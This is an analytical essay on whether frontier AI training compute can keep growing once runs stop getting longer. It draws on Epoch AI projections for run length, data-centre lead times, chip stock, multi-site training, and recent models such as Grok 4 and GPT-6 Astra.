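In 2025, Epoch AI projected that frontier runs would reach their maximum length of about nine months in May 2027. After that, training compute could grow only if developers used more or faster chips, or used their chips more efficiently. Unless developers added computing power faster than before, growth would slow from about 4.8x a year to 3.4x. But the largest runs of known length have not become longer since 2023, so longer runs may already have stopped contributing to compute growth.

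### When runs would reach the ceiling

Epoch AI got the date by extending its trend in training time, which grows 1.4x a year, until it met the ceiling of 8.6 months, which comes from how fast chips and methods improve. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. To calculate it, Epoch AI repeatedly drew a trend and a ceiling at random from its bootstrap samples, worked out when they would meet, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the dates.

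Much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the ceiling. If run length grew at exactly 1.4x a year, runs would reach the low end of the ceiling's range (6.1 months) in about May 2026 and the high end (14.2 months) in about November 2028.

A bigger problem is that recent runs seem to be shorter than the trend predicts. The trend implies runs of about seven months by October 2026, but Grok 3, the last frontier model with a listed duration, trained for three months. If runs still take three months and now start lengthening by 1.4x a year again, they will reach 8.6 months around the end of 2029, after Epoch AI's interval ends.

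The preview version of Epoch AI's later analysis uses a limit of one year instead. In it, the trend in actual compute meets the trend in compute for hypothetical one-year runs in March 2029, with a 90 per cent interval from February 2028 to November 2030. The overview on the same page gives a much wider interval, 2026 to 2036, with no explanation for the difference. The wider interval seems more realistic, because the compute of one-year runs could be growing by anywhere from 2.3x to 4.3x a year. Allowing three-year runs delays the meeting point only to 2031.

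### A gain that developers can make only once

Lengthening a run from three months to nine triples its compute on the same chips. With run length growing 1.4x a year, this takes 3.3 years. If runs stop getting longer at that point, compute growth falls from 4.8x a year to about 3.4x (4.8 / 1.4). The table shows both paths from the same starting point.

| Years | Compute at 4.8x a year | Compute at 3.4x a year | Gap | Gap in months of algorithmic progress at 3x a year |
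|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4x | 3.7 |
| 2 | 23 | 12 | 2.0x | 7.4 |
| 3 | 111 | 40 | 2.7x | 11.0 |

After three years, a developer on the slower path would need methods 11 months ahead of its rival's to match the rival's effective compute. It would reach that level only about five months after the rival, because it keeps adding chips while its methods improve, and its effective compute therefore grows about tenfold a year.

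The loss also has a limit. If runs stay at three months instead of lengthening to nine, training compute ends up at a third of what it would have been, and the gap stops growing there. For example, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If that increase included a tripling of run length, keeping runs the same length would reduce it to about 330 times.

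Developers would lose even less than a factor of three. If both runs finish on the same date, a nine-month run has only about 1.5 times the effective compute of a three-month run, a difference equivalent to four to five months of algorithmic progress.

### Building larger sites faster

To keep compute growing at 4.8x a year without longer runs, developers would have to increase the computing power used in each run by that much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or 2.5x a year. The record for a single site has grown faster since August 2024, at 3.3x a year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but if they are comparable, faster building has contributed an extra factor of about 1.3 a year, almost as much as longer runs used to contribute.

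That may not last. In Epoch AI's June 2026 list of sites, xAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. No site is due to pass it until October 2027, when one for Google DeepMind should reach 2 million. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million in January 2028. The capacity of the largest site would therefore grow by only about 2.2x a year from July 2026 to January 2028. While the largest site hardly grows, other companies are catching up with Colossus 2, so more of them will be able to train very large models.

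Developers can't quickly change these plans. Epoch AI estimates how long a company has to wait for new compute at different levels of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
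| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. This figure is loose, since Epoch AI's analysis elsewhere implies eight months and describes four as plausible. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2x a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. Adding a year for each tenfold increase would alone cause a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it expects investors to pay for expansion in steps and wait for the returns on each one, so the delays accumulate.

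So far, growth has been faster than this. OpenAI committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Large data centres have also been built quickly. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Even at that speed, if a developer discovered in 2027 that it couldn't usefully train for longer, a site it ordered in response wouldn't be ready until about 2029. Until then, it could use more of its existing chips for a run.

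### A larger share of existing chips

The total computing power of the world's AI chips is growing more slowly than either path in the first table, so the largest run can stay on either path only by using a growing share of that total. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total had grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022. An earlier figure of 2.3x a year covers only Nvidia chips and starts in 2019.

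The current rate is probably closer to 2.5x a year. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. A November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI is similar, at 2.6x growth in compute capacity over a year.

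*AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity while it was running. The next table shows how long that share would take to reach 100 per cent if installed capacity grows 2.5x a year.

| Growth in computing power used for the largest run | Yearly increase in its share | Time to reach a quarter of the world's stock | Time to reach all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
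| 4.8x a year | 1.9x | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 3.4x a year | 1.4x | 7.3 years | 11.7 years |

Developers who replace longer runs with more chips therefore reach this limit in about half the time. No company will train one model on all the world's chips, so growth has to slow to the rate of chip production well before the last column. That slowdown, from 3.4x to 2.5x, would be nearly as large proportionally as the drop from 4.8x to 3.4x when runs stop getting longer.

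Individual companies' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is now growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's November figures. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute. If they quadruple it every year while the total triples, they have about 80 per cent of the total within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

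A developer can also move chips from customers to research. Training, research and internal use took at least 52 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66 per cent a year later, according to calculations based on Tom's Hardware's reading of the company's prospectus. The share for paying customers fell from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent. The share for training, research and internal use therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3, which could nearly make up for a year in which runs didn't get longer, if the final run's compute grew in proportion. But raising that share from 66 per cent to 100 would add only another factor of 1.5 and leave Anthropic no chips to serve customers.

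Serving customers may well take back some of this compute. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, grew 4.6x in a year. This capacity grew faster than the stock of chips because companies got more out of each chip. But demand for tokens seems to be growing even faster.

Companies can also train on chips that customers leave idle at night. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used most of the chips in Amazon's Project Rainier to serve customers, and trained on some of them in the evening, pausing those runs during the day. A run that needs 90 days of continuous training would take 216 days if it got the chips for ten hours a night. The extra days add no compute, so a return to longer runs wouldn't necessarily mean that training compute was growing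 faster.

### Joining several sites

If a developer's largest site is too small for a training run, it can spread the run over several sites. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across more than one cluster. The preview analysis treats multi-site training and building larger clusters faster as the two main ways to keep compute growing once runs stop getting longer.

By June 2026, OpenAI's sites include the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s at Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, 510,000 at Stargate Abilene in Texas, and 450,000 at Fairwater Wisconsin, according to Epoch AI's list. Together, the three have 2.3 times the computing power of the Atlanta site alone. Using all of them for one run would raise its compute by as much as lengthening runs by 1.4x a year for two and a half years.

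This is an upper limit, because OpenAI shares both Fairwater sites with Microsoft and needs chips for its customers. Connections between sites could probably handle a run of this size, though with some loss of efficiency. But joining sites is another gain a developer can make only once. After a run has used every large site the company has, later runs can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

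### Whether training compute has slowed

In July 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. A recent slowdown might not show up in this six-year average. The largest known run was still Grok 4, released a year earlier, so either growth has slowed or some company has trained a larger model without disclosing enough for an estimate. Both are plausible, because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

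GPT-6 Astra offers a rough test. If the largest run had grown by 4.8x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by Astra's release in September 2026. Astra's estimated training compute was about a quarter of that, 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on its chip count and assuming 90 days of training.

To be on the trend with the same chips, Astra would have had to train for about a year, which is longer than Epoch AI's ceiling. To get there in three months, it would have needed the equivalent of about a million H100s, or 58 per cent of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The estimate of Astra's training compute could easily be too low by a factor of two or more, since Astra may have trained for longer than 90 days or used number formats in which its chips run faster. Even then, Astra would probably be below the trend.

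If growth in training compute has slowed since Grok 4, run length is unlikely to be the reason, because runs had stopped getting longer by 2023, well before any slowdown. A smaller share of chips is a better explanation. Astra probably used a smaller share of OpenAI's compute than GPT-4.5 did. Its chips were equivalent to about 1.6 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, less than the 2.5 per cent that *AI in 2030* gave for a frontier run.
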